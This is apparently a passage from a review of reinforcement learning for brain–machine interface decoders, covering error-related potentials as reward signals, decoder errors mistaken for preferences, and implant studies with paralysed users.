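The choice model may also be wrong. The formula for P(a | x) treats occasional choices of B as noise and fixes the amount of noise. A calm rat with a mild preference and a distracted rat with a strong one might both choose A 70% of the time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) makes the general point that a change in reward size can cancel out a change in noise. An animal might even prefer B but habitually choose badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann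 (2018) that many pairs of goals and decision habits fit the same behaviour, and that picking the simplest pair does not generally reveal the true goal. If the assumed model is wrong, the calculation still produces a reward, but it may not be the agent's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless for a decoder that stays in one task, because any of the equivalent rewards would lead it to the same actions. It becomes a problem when the task changes. For example, the reward r(x, a) = log P(a | x) fits perfectly, but it simply favours whatever the user usually does, so it can't guide the decoder when the usual object has moved or the user needs something new.

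Researchers can narrow the possibilities by observing the same user in situations where the same actions have different consequences. They can also collect behaviour in tasks where they already know the reward, as *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes, and learn from those examples how this user's choices relate to their goals. But the second method requires the labelled sessions that a brain-derived reward was supposed to replace.

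### When decoder errors look like preferences

The rat in Tan and colleagues' 2022 study pressed the levers itself, so its actions reflected its choices. A paralysed user's only observable actions are the device's movements, which reflect both the user's choices and the decoder's mistakes.

Suppose a user wants option A on 70% of trials and option B on the rest, and the decoder reads either choice correctly 80% of the time. The device goes to A when the user wants A and the decoder is right, or when the user wants B and the decoder is wrong:

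0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

An algorithm that treats these movements as choices calculates log-odds of log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. The true figure is 0.85, so the algorithm estimates the user's preference at little more than half its actual strength. Collecting more movements would reduce the uncertainty of the estimate but would not correct this error.

If the decoder's accuracy c is known and is the same for both options, a simple formula recovers the share of trials p on which the user wanted A from the share q on which the device went there:

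p = (q − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. But measuring c requires trials in which someone knows what the user wanted, and drift can change c afterwards. If c falls to 0.7 without anyone noticing, the device goes to A on 58% of trials and the formula gives 63% instead of 70%.

If a decoder misreads one option more often than the other, the inferred preference can reverse. Suppose a user wants A on 60% of trials, and the decoder reads A correctly 70% of the time and B 95% of the time. Its overall accuracy is again 80%, but the device goes to A on only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% of trials. The log-odds are then −0.24 instead of +0.41, so the algorithm would incorrectly infer a preference for B.

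*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes a similar problem in studies of how people choose routes, where the inferred reward can reflect constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a commuter may always take the bus because they have no car, not because they prefer it. In a brain–machine interface, the decoder is such a constraint because its errors can make the executed action differ from the one the user intended. A better model would treat the intended action as hidden and include the probability of each kind of decoder error, but it would need a recent estimate of those probabilities.

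The mistake becomes more serious if the inferred reward is used to train the decoder. In the last example, the decoder reads A poorly, so B looks preferable. Rewarding B makes the decoder choose it more often, and the next batch of movements then seems to confirm the preference. To break this loop, the system needs evidence of what the user wanted from a source other than the device's movements, such as a choice the user has confirmed or a brain response to the device's mistakes.

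## Teaching a robot through the brain's response to mistakes

An error-related potential (ErrP) usually appears within half a second of a device's mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it and a classifier can turn it into a reward, so the user only has to watch the device and notice its mistakes.

*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes the brain's typical response when an interface misreads a command. Compared with the response to a correct movement, the voltage over the front and middle of the head rises about 200 milliseconds after the user sees the result, falls at about 250 milliseconds and rises further at about 320. The likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Similar responses occur when people see a machine or another person make a mistake, and when they make one themselves, in which case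 the response starts 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong key press.

The response is also fairly stable. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that classifiers performed as well several months after calibration as at the start, which is useful when the decoder's own inputs drift. But the response's timing varies with the task. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found different peaks in different studies even when the tasks were similar, and could not say which peaks to expect from which kind of mistake.

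### Detecting the response to a single movement

An ErrP measures only a few microvolts, less than the ordinary brain activity around it. Researchers can reveal its shape by averaging hundreds of trials, but a learning device needs a verdict after every movement. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, obtained one as follows:

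1. They kept only the slow part of the signal, between 1 and 10 cycles per second.
2. From eight electrodes, they took the period from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the device began to move. This gave 312 numbers.
3. They selected the numbers that best separated right from wrong movements in the calibration data, 36 on average.
4. A linear classifier multiplied each number by a weight, added up the products and labelled the movement as right or wrong depending on which side of a threshold the total fell.

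To calibrate the classifier, each person watched the device make about 350 movements in which the target was known. Of these, 20% were deliberate errors, which gave only about 70 examples of a mistake. Calibration took 25 minutes on average and never more than 45.

### Twelve people and three devices

Iturrate and colleagues tested whether the brain's responses to mistakes could teach a device to reach a target. On separate days, 12 able-bodied volunteers aged 23 or 24 each watched a cursor on a line, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm. The real arm stood two metres away and pointed at positions on a transparent panel between it and the volunteer. The volunteers knew the target's location, which was not given to the device.

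The device learned by Q-learning, with its own position as the state instead of the user's brain activity. The participants therefore sent no commands, and their brains supplied only the reward: −1 if the classifier detected an error and +1 otherwise. The learning rate η was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.4. Suppose the arm's estimate for "left" is 0.2, the classifier detects no error, and the best estimate at the new position is 0.5. The new estimate for "left" is

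0.2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3

Each run lasted 100 movements and began with all estimates at zero, so the device moved at random at first. The share of random movements then fell gradually, but never below 20%. Whenever the device reached the target, the software moved it to a new starting position and left the target in place.

| | Cursor | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 9 | 13 | 13 |
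| Possible movements | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Verdicts that were correct | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Targets reached per run, moving at random | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Targets reached per run, learning | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Final route length (shortest route = 1) | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The cursor had essentially learned its task. A fifth of its movements were still random, and half of those would have gone the wrong way, so even with a perfectly learned route it would have needed about 1.25 times the minimum number of movements. Random movements explain less of the arms' detours. The arms had up to 52 combinations of position and movement to learn about, and could try each only a few times in a run.

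The classifier was better than chance for everyone except one person with the simulated arm. Its accuracy stayed about the same throughout a run even as the share of wrong movements fell, which suggests that it was not much better at recognising right movements than wrong ones. The difference was larger in other studies. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment with touch and vision in which the classifier recognised about 70% of correct trials but only about 50% of errors. They suspect that calibrating classifiers on few mistakes biases them towards judging trials correct.

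A quarter of the verdicts were wrong, but this did less harm here than it would have under the marmosets' learning rule. If we ignore future rewards, the estimate for a correct movement settles near the average verdict, which is about 0.47 at this accuracy. A false penalty then lowers the estimate by 0.15 and a reward raises it by 0.05, so three rewards offset one false penalty, compared with 19 in the earlier example using the marmosets' rule.

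### What carried over to new targets

For both arms, Iturrate and colleagues calibrated the classifier with targets at the top and bottom, then also tested it with targets on the left and right. The simulated arm reached 14.4 left and right targets per run and the real arm 12.5, about as many as with the top and bottom targets.

A scalp classifier meant to detect a person's judgement of a movement could instead be detecting its direction, because people's eyes follow the device and eye movements produce voltages of their own. The rat experiment with a nucleus accumbens critic had a similar weakness, because it used a single target and moving towards it always meant moving in the same direction. Iturrate and colleagues checked whether their classifier could tell one direction of movement from another when the person's judgement was the same. It was right about half the time, no better than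 guessing, so it evidently relied on the judgement.

However, only the classifier carried over. The arm started each run with no stored routes and had to learn the way to each target again. With an average of 3.25 seconds between movements, a run took over five minutes. A person who wanted a cup and then a telephone would have to wait while the arm learned both routes, unless the device stored them and only had to identify which one the person wanted.

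Watching also takes effort. Nine other people rated the workload of the three tasks on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. The average ratings were 28 for the cursor, 42 for the simulated arm and 47 for the real one.

### Simulated arms and recordings made with another robot

A yes-or-no verdict discards how sure the classifier was. Two studies from Korea University in 2025 instead used the estimated probability p of an ErrP as a graded reward for simulated arms. In the earlier study, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained an arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The brain-derived reward was

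r = 1 − p

They multiplied this by a weight and combined it with a task reward for success and a penalty for collisions. They compared the result with two baselines. The sparse baseline used only the task reward and penalty, while the dense one added a designer's reward for staying close to an ideal path. Each arm trained for 150,000 steps. These were the results in the last third of training:

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
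|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sparse plus brain-derived | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The brain-derived reward thus helped the arm succeed, but the arm's path was no more efficient than with the sparse reward. The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports the same experiment with the same figures, so it is not a replication.

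The brain signals used to train this simulated arm came from recordings that Ehrlich and Cheng had made of 12 people with a different robot, so nobody watched the arm itself. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, each person in that experiment pressed a key to indicate a direction, and the robot turned its head either that way or another way. For each person, Kim and colleagues trained a small neural network on the other 11 people's recordings, then used it to classify that person's recordings while the arm learned. Most of these classifiers were 70–90% accurate.

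Neither paper explains how the software matched a recording to each movement of the arm. If the recordings played in order, the reward was unrelated to the arm's movements. If the software played an "error" recording whenever the arm made a bad movement, the researchers had set the rule for what counted as bad, and the recordings only added realistic noise. In that case, the experiment is a useful test of whether a robot can learn from rewards as unreliable as real ErrPs.

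The experiment cannot show that the arm learned what people want. Kim and colleagues point out that people often prefer an arm to keep well clear of obstacles, even if the route is longer, and they hope ErrPs will convey such preferences. But the 12 people had reacted to a turning head, so their recordings don't measure how close they think an arm should pass to a cereal box.

Repeating the experiment live would be difficult, because a person judging 150,000 steps at one every three seconds would need 125 hours. Akinola and colleagues reduced the watching time in a 2020 study, reviewed by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues. Seven people watched a simulated robot find its way past obstacles, and their ErrPs trained a model to predict their judgements. That model guided the robot's early exploration, and the robot then continued learning from an ordinary task reward. It did about as well as a robot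 given a detailed reward written by a designer, but the published results cover only the five people whose ErrPs the classifier could detect well enough.

### How much weight to give the brain

The later Korean study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with a simulated seven-joint arm that had to lift an object and carry it between obstacles. It changed the brain-derived reward to 0.5 − p, which is negative when a mistake is probable. With p = 0.8, the earlier formula gives +0.2 and the later one −0.3.

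Subtracting 0.5 from the reward at each step can change which behaviour is best if success ends the attempt, but not if every attempt lasts equally long. Under the earlier formula, the arm receives some reward at almost every step, even for movements that probably look wrong, so it may collect more reward overall by delaying success, like the cursor that learned to hover. The later formula reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because the arm still receives a reward for each step that looks right.

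After 250,000 training steps, the results for different weights were:

| Weight on brain-derived reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.71 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0.77 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.73 | 1.86 |

The average number of collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2, although the paper concludes that small to moderate weights reduced collisions. The arm with a weight of 0.5 had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes. The paper attributes this to excessive caution, which it suggests could be useful where safety matters most, but an arm that avoids collisions by seldom finishing its task is not much help to a user. None of these differences is reliable, because the number of collisions varied so widely, with standard deviations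 of 9 to 16.

The best weight differed between the two studies. Kim and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the highest returns with 0.7, whereas in the later study performance levelled off or declined from 0.4 upwards. The studies used different tasks and formulas, and the effect of a weight also depends on the size of the other rewards. If the designer doubles the reward for success, a weight of 0.3 gives the brain signal half as much relative influence as before. A weight that works for one task is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another. Kim and colleagues suggest starting low and raising the weight during training, but they did not test this.

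### What the response leaves out

An ErrP marks a perceived mistake but does not show what the device should have done, and it may not show how bad the mistake was. In a 2010 experiment with two people, Iturrate and colleagues could distinguish large errors from small ones with about 70% and 60% accuracy. When they tried again with four people and a five-joint robot arm, they detected errors with 80% accuracy but could not tell large errors from small ones.

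A short list of possible goals makes up for much of this. Suppose there are four equally likely targets, at the upper left, lower left, upper right and lower right, and the classifier is 75% accurate. The arm moves left and the classifier detects an error. Each right-hand target now has a probability of 37.5% and each left-hand one 12.5%. The arm then moves up and the classifier detects nothing. The probabilities become:

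- Upper right: 56%
- Lower right: 19%
- Upper left: 19%
- Lower left: 6%

Two unreliable readings of a user's error-related potentials (ErrPs) can together make one target clearly the most likely. Iturrate and colleagues used this approach in 2013 with four people and a grid of 25 positions. They calculated the best route to every position in advance and used ErrPs only to infer which position the person wanted. The cursor reached the target in 21 to 25 steps, where random movement would have taken about 150.

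The same idea can replace calibration. In a later experiment with eight people, the program compared all the possible targets to find the one that would make the person's brain responses most consistent, with one pattern for steps towards it and another for steps away. This method reached an average of 6.9 correct targets, compared with 4.0 in a simulation of ordinary calibration, because it could start at once. It also reached more wrong targets, 1.5 compared with 0.1. It cannot help a user whose target is not among those the program considers.

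The response also depends on attention. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that people tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they merely watch a device than when they control it. This is encouraging for a brain–machine interface, which the user controls, but less so if the user leaves most of the control to an assistant. If a distracted user produces no ErrP, the classifier will probably label the movement as correct, and the device will learn from a reward the user did not intend. A system could suspend learning when the user looks away, but this would miss a user who stares at the robot while thinking about something else.

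ErrPs seem to arise when the outcome differs from what the person predicted, so someone whose device fails all the time might stop producing them, just when the device most needs correcting. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. ErrPs became smaller when researchers raised the share of errors to 40% or 50%, but they did not disappear, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues cite a study that still found them at 80%. In the 2015 experiment, the devices moved at random at first, and the classifier was no less accurate then than later. But those runs lasted a few minutes, and a user who has put up with the same fault for a month may have learned to expect it.

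Users can also be mistaken. If the arm moves away from the mug to avoid a laptop, a user who hasn't noticed the laptop may perceive an error, and the resulting ErrP will penalise a sensible detour. Showing the planned route beforehand might prevent this, because the user would then expect the detour.

During continuous movement, the classifier has no set time at which to look for the response. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, had 15 people steer a robot arm by hand and stopped it unexpectedly in 30% of trials. Their classifier searched the signal continuously, detected 70% of the errors and correctly reported no error 86.8% of the time. But a sudden stop is easier to notice than a slow drift off course. In work that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues review, gradual errors produced no recognisable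 pattern of their own, though a detector trained on sudden errors could still find them.

Chavarriaga and colleagues argue that error detection can be less accurate when it is used for learning than when it is used for immediate correction, provided the device already works acceptably. When an interface undoes a command because of a false detection, the user sees it happen. Some users of a spelling program preferred it without automatic correction even though the classifier detected their ErrPs well. Users do not see a false detection that only changes a learning device's estimates, so it annoys them less, but they also cannot object to it and may later notice only that the device has got worse.

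### Whether people with paralysis produce usable signals

*Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury* (Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 people with spinal cord injuries to 11 able-bodied people of the same sex and similar age. Participants moved a joystick with one shoulder, and a symbol on a screen then showed whether the movement had been right. The ErrPs had the same general shape in both groups but were weaker in the injured group. The late positive peak averaged 1.29 microvolts in the injured group, compared with 2.79 in the able-bodied group, and the negative peak before it was nearly absent. Neither the level of the injury nor the time since it happened explained the differences. Five of the 11 injured participants had injuries below the neck, which normally leave the arms unaffected, so the group was less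 disabled than the people most likely to need a brain-controlled arm.

A weaker average response may still be detectable on single trials. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues tested this in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials in participants* (2020). They trained a classifier on able-bodied people and used it, without calibration, with people who had spinal cord injuries. Eight injured people and eight controls steered a robot arm. According to *Feel Your Reach*, an overview of the group's project, the injured participants' ErrPs were weaker on average and varied more from person to person. But in both groups, the classifier performed better than chance for those who produced a clear ErrP. Clinicians would therefore have to test each user, and some may not have a usable signal.

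Some evidence also comes from people with other conditions. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a spelling program that used ErrPs to correct its mistakes. Six people tried it, five with ALS and one with muscular dystrophy, and they gained 0.37 bits of information per trial, compared with 0.73 for able-bodied people of similar age. In *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022) studied 43 people who had cerebral palsy, an amputation or a stroke, but they used a sham interface and analysed the recordings afterwards.

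*Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* (Mondini, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2024) included a participant closer to the intended user, a man with a complete spinal cord injury at the top of the neck who breathes with a ventilator and can move only his eyes and, slightly, his face and head. He and 12 able-bodied people steered a cursor by attempting arm movements. In about 30% of trials the cursor suddenly turned 90 degrees off course, and it returned if the software detected an ErrP. The error responses resembled those in earlier studies, but the interface performed worse than systems that had decoded movement or errors alone. Mondini and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task and the length of the session, about four and a half hours.

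All of these studies used ErrPs to detect or correct mistakes, not to train a device. Among the reinforcement-learning experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list, only the one by Roset and colleagues included a paralysed person. The critic was right 68.8% of the time for an able-bodied participant and slightly less often for him.

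## What people with paralysis have tested so far

In Roset and colleagues' experiment, a paralysed man's brain responses trained the decoder while he was using it, but the electrodes were on his scalp. Implants give much better control, but the evidence that they could support this kind of learning comes from replayed recordings. In *Unsupervised adaptation of an ECoG based brain–computer interface using neural correlates*, Rouanne, Costecalde and colleagues (2022) wrote that, as far as they knew, interfaces had adapted to the brain's evaluation of their performance only in communication, not in complex movement. One such communication interface was the scalp-controlled speller that Spüler, Rosenstiel and Bogdan (2012) kept at 96% accuracy in *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface*. The 2022 study and a later one from the same clinical trial were preparation for a live test,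 but neither included one. Meanwhile, people with implants have kept control for months with methods that need no reward.

### Predicting satisfaction with a walking avatar

The later study, *NEuroMOrphic Neural-Response Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics' Control*, used data from a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) after a complete spinal cord injury in the neck. He had two wireless ECoG implants over the motor cortex. A screen showed him an avatar that could stand still or walk, and an instruction telling him which it should do. He imagined moving his legs to make it walk, and a previously trained decoder turned his brain activity into the avatar's state. He completed nine sessions of about 11 minutes over 99 days.

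The researchers used the first seven sessions to train a new movement decoder and a critic, and the last two to test them. Every tenth of a second, the decoder chose "idle" or "walk". The critic received the same brain activity plus one of these two states, and predicted whether the result was satisfactory.

The labelling procedure counted the avatar's state as satisfactory if it matched the instruction, after allowing a short delay each time the instruction changed. Nobody asked the man whether he was satisfied. If he lost concentration and the avatar correctly stood still, the state was labelled "unsatisfactory" anyway. The developers acknowledge that the labels do not depend on his opinion and cannot distinguish his lapses from the decoder's mistakes.

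The critic did best when it received the instruction itself, with a balanced accuracy of 75% and 76% in the two test sessions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two kinds of moment, so guessing gives 50%. But a critic that receives the instruction may not need any sign of satisfaction. It could use activity in the motor cortex to detect whether the man was imagining walking, and compare that with the instruction.

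At home there is no instruction, so the developers also gave the critic the movement decoder's output instead. They then let the critic's verdicts correct that output. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two test sessions under four ways of training:

| Target for the movement decoder | State given to the critic in training | Critic | Movement decoder alone | With the critic's corrections |
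|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 63%, 56% | 84%, 77% | 81%, 76% |
| Instruction | Mostly decoder output | 56%, 55% | 84%, 77% | 79%, 77% |
| Reversed after an error | Instruction, reversed after an error | 53%, 50% | 83%, 83% | 87%, 87% |
| Reversed after an error | Mostly decoder output, reversed after an error | 68%, 64% | 84%, 84% | 87%, 88% |

The critic's corrections helped in the last two versions but not in the first two. The developers conclude that even an imperfect critic can improve movement decoding. However, the critic in the third row was hardly better than guessing, yet it improved the movement decoder as much as the better critic in the fourth did. The gain therefore probably did not come from recognising dissatisfaction. The critic may have acted as a second movement decoder, detecting when the brain activity did not fit the chosen state.

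The reversed targets also make the result harder to interpret. If the instruction was "walk" and the avatar stood still, the developers changed the training target to "idle". Because there were only two states, the reversed target matched what the avatar had done. The movement decoder was therefore trained to reproduce the original decoder's output, including its mistakes. If the test scores also used reversed targets, the gain would show closer agreement with the original decoder, not with the instructions the man was given.

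Even the best critic would have been a risky source of training feedback. The paper's scores imply that only about 8% of moments in the first test session and 6% in the second were labelled "unsatisfactory". The critic caught 59% and 43% of these, respectively, but also flagged 23% and 15% of the satisfactory moments. Because satisfactory moments were much more common, more than four in five of its penalties were false.

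No decoder learned from those penalties. The developers trained the weights on labelled examples, and the critic only corrected outputs during the replay. They left live adaptation with a true reinforcement-learning algorithm for later work, and they want to ask patients directly how satisfied they are. A follow-up, *Improved NEuroMOrphic Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics Control* (2026), used a larger database and reported better accuracy on new test data. It also changed how the critic's predictions correct the movement decoder, to suit how the training data were labelled.

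### Making labels from a weak critic

Rouanne and colleagues had already used a weak critic more carefully. Like Prins and colleagues, they let the decoder learn only when confidence in the critic's output was high, but they derived their confidence measure from real brain activity.

Their participant was a 28-year-old man with tetraplegia. In one task, he imagined hand and wrist movements to control a virtual exoskeleton with four possible movements. In the other, he steered a cursor to one of eight targets. The system worked as follows:

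1. The critic gave each moment a score based on one second of motor cortex activity.
2. The software kept a moment only if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for correct moments, or more than one below the average for wrong ones.
3. If the verdict was "correct", the decoder's output became the training label. If it was "wrong", the software used the decoder's second choice for the exoskeleton and discarded the moment for the cursor.
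4. After every 15 seconds of labelled data, the software updated the decoder by supervised learning.

Suppose the decoder ranks "right hand" first and "right wrist" second, and the critic classifies "right hand" as a mistake with high confidence. The software then trains the decoder to output "right wrist" for that brain activity. With four options, the decoder learns more from a penalty this way than it would under the marmosets' rule, but it is trained on another wrong answer if the correct one was ranked third or fourth.

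The critic again needed labels for its own training. For the cursor, Rouanne and colleagues measured the angle between its direction and the direct path to the target, averaged over half a second. They labelled angles below 60° correct and those above 90° wrong, and left out anything in between. They chose these limits after discussing with the participant which movements he considered right or wrong, but he did not judge individual movements.

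| | Exoskeleton | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's score over all moments (guessing = 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Confident verdicts that were correct | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| Resulting labels that were correct | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Decoder trained with shuffled verdicts | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| Decoder trained with the critic's verdicts | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Decoder trained with true labels | 0.82 | 0.20 |

For the exoskeleton decoder, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect decoder scores 1. For the cursor decoder, a movement straight to the target scores 1 and one at right angles scores 0.

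Both decoders started untrained and clearly outperformed decoders given shuffled labels, so the critic supplied useful information. For the exoskeleton, the system closed roughly three quarters of the performance gap between shuffled and true labels. The cursor results are less impressive, since even the decoder given true labels scored only 0.20.

This was also a replay, so the man's brain never reacted to the new decoders' own mistakes. A decoder that has just started learning makes more frequent and more erratic mistakes, and the critic might classify the brain's response to them less accurately. Rouanne and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to a live test and named it as the next step.

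Researchers can already update a decoder while someone is using it. In 2022, the same French group reported live control of both arms of an exoskeleton in *An adaptive closed-loop ECoG decoder for long-term and stable bimanual control* (Moly, Costecalde and colleagues). But Rouanne and colleagues describe the trial's decoder training as supervised, with researchers setting the task. NEMO-BMI, the European project behind the avatar study, aims to remove that supervision by training the decoder while people use the device unaided, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database.

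In both French studies, the critic used signals from the same implants as the movement decoder, so the user would not need further surgery. Rouanne and colleagues trained and tested their critic on different sessions, which suggests that the signal lasts for at least weeks.

### Working out the target from the cursor's path

Wilson and colleagues guessed the user's target from the cursor's movement and used that guess as a label, instead of using a critic. Someone who moves a cursor steadily towards a corner of the screen probably wants something there.

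Their software divides the screen into a grid of possible targets, for example 20 by 20. It calculates how well each target would explain the cursor's position and velocity at each moment, then finds the sequence of targets that best explains the whole path. This method uses a hidden Markov model, in which the user's target is hidden, changes from time to time, and affects how the cursor moves. Suppose two icons are equally likely at first, and three independent velocity readings are each twice as likely if the user wants the mail icon as if they want the other. The odds in favour of mail become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The software then retrains the decoder on the inferred targets, giving more weight to those inferred with greater certainty.

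An inferred target gives the right direction, not only a good-or-bad verdict, and the method needs no brain signal other than the one that already moves the cursor.

The researchers first tested it on pairs of sessions from their five years of recordings with one participant, T5, a man with a spinal cord injury. They fitted a decoder to the earlier session, recalibrated it on the later one and compared the result with two methods that realign the brain activity itself. All three did about equally well over short gaps, reaching around 90% of the performance of supervised recalibration. All three failed when the activity had changed too much, roughly when the best decoder weights had turned by 90° or more.

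Frequent small updates solved much of this problem in a simulation of two months of cursor use. By day 60, reaching a target took 9.6 seconds with the decoder's original weights, 1.50 seconds with regular updates using target inference, and 1.54 seconds with supervised recalibration. With regular realignment of the brain activity, it took about twice as long as with supervised recalibration, because each small error carried over into the next update.

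In the simulation, target inference could recover even from large errors, which it could not do in the replays. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the live user's corrections, which usually bring the cursor to the target eventually and so reveal which target the user intended.

The live test with T5 had sessions on days 0, 5, 7, 12, 14 and 28, and only the first included supervised training. The target-inference decoder consistently beat both a decoder with fixed weights and one that realigned the brain activity, and its lead was largest when the signals had changed most. The fixed decoder, which still corrected for shifts in average activity, took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 on day 28. T5's brain activity had apparently moved back towards its original pattern, so drift does not always keep growing.

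T5 was still moving to on-screen targets, even though the software did not know where they were. To get closer to ordinary use, the researchers used recordings of a second man, T11, as he wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. They trained decoders on the inferred targets and tested them on separate recordings with known targets. The decoders improved with more data but did not quite match supervised training. These decoders were tested only on recordings, so this approach, too, still needs a live test during everyday computer use.

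### Keeping the same decoder from day to day

Another approach is to carry the decoder over from one day to the next and keep adapting it. A team at the University of California, San Francisco did this with a person with tetraplegia who controlled a cursor through a pad of 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Freeman (2020) reports in *Stable recordings enable ‘plug-and-play’ control of brain–computer interface* that the person no longer needed extensive daily retraining.

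This helps both the user and the decoder learn. Karunesh Ganguly, the study's senior author, told Today's Medical Developments that daily resets are like making someone learn to ride a bike from scratch again and again. A decoder that learns from reward could cause the same problem if it changes too readily. The marmosets' decoder switched to a different mapping after a single wrong movement, which did no harm in a task with two choices but could undo weeks of a person's practice with a cursor.

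A decoder may need no adaptation if the signals are steady enough. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023), the participant with ALS used a speech interface for three months without recalibration. Any learning decoder meant for such a user would have to perform better than a fixed one.

### Nearly two years with a speech implant

People had already used ECoG implants independently at home, but those systems decoded clicks, which are a slower way to communicate than attempted speech. Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, used speech decoding in the daily life of a man with ALS, who had four electrode arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. The decoder turns his attempts to speak into probabilities for 39 speech sounds and silence, and language models turn these into sentences.

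In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the man spent 30 minutes on the first day training the decoder by attempting to say given sentences, after which it reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. After another 1.4 hours of training on the second day, it reached 90.2% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Later, at home, he chose how many prompted sentences to start each day with, from 0 to 20.

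The rest of the calibration ran in the background while he talked. After each sentence, he could correct the text, and then he rated it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. After five or six new sentences, the software began to adjust the decoder for that day. It mixed the day's data with data from three earlier days to keep the decoder from adapting too closely to the latest sentences. It also set aside about a third of the new sentences for testing, and kept an update only if the decoder did better on them. There is no comparable set of correct answers for testing a decoder that learns from an unreliable critic.

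Over nearly two years, he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. These were his ratings:

| Rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he had edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

In formal tests with given sentences, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. The 53.3% figure is not directly comparable because it counts entirely correct sentences, and one wrong word spoils a sentence. He also usually spoke silently at home, which was less tiring but less accurate, at 96.5% of words in the tests. His sentences averaged about 11 words, and if errors struck words independently, 96.5% accuracy would make about 68% of sentences that long entirely correct, still well above 53.3%. Earlier, weaker decoders explain part of the gap. Card and colleagues also acknowledge that free conversation was less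 consistently accurate than the tests, so laboratory results can overstate how accurate a device will be at home.

In the study's supplement, the man answers the researchers' questions about explicitly rating the system's sentences. He called a sentence "mostly correct" if at least two thirds of it was right, and estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time. Three or four times a week he switched the ratings off, for example when he moved his chair too far from the eye tracker or needed to speak quickly in an emergency. Card and colleagues also list a major bug in the background calibration. When they fixed it on day 412, accuracy in everyday use rose immediately. The system had seemed to work before the fix, but for some time it had been learning less well than it should.

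Training on confirmed sentences introduced a bias, because the decoder learned mostly from sentences it already handled fairly well. The man could usually correct a word or two, but he tended to skip sentences that the decoder had got completely wrong. Reinforcement learning could also use the "incorrect" ratings, although a single penalty for an 11-word sentence would not show which sounds the decoder had misread.

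His cursor decoder was updated or prepared with data from a calibration task with known targets; it did not learn in the background. The newest version relied on data from up to 44 earlier sessions. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he recalls his elation when the speech decoder first worked, but calls the decoder only half of the puzzle because he also needed mouse control to work independently.

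### Where reward could still add something

Reward is most useful where the user can judge a result but cannot supply the correct answer. For example, a man can tell that a robot arm came too close to his eye on its way to his mouth, but he cannot write down the path it should have taken. When he sees a wrong sentence, by contrast, he can type the right one.

Target inference works on a screen because people move a cursor towards places and stop there. In tasks without a list of targets, such as wiping a table, stroking a cat or steering a wheelchair through a crowd, the user often cares about the whole movement, and its end point explains little. A critic that evaluates every moment, like the one Rouanne and colleagues built, suits such tasks better in principle. But they trained it on angles to a known target, which nobody can compute for stroking a cat. The critic would have to learn in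 one task and still work in another, which they suggest for future research.

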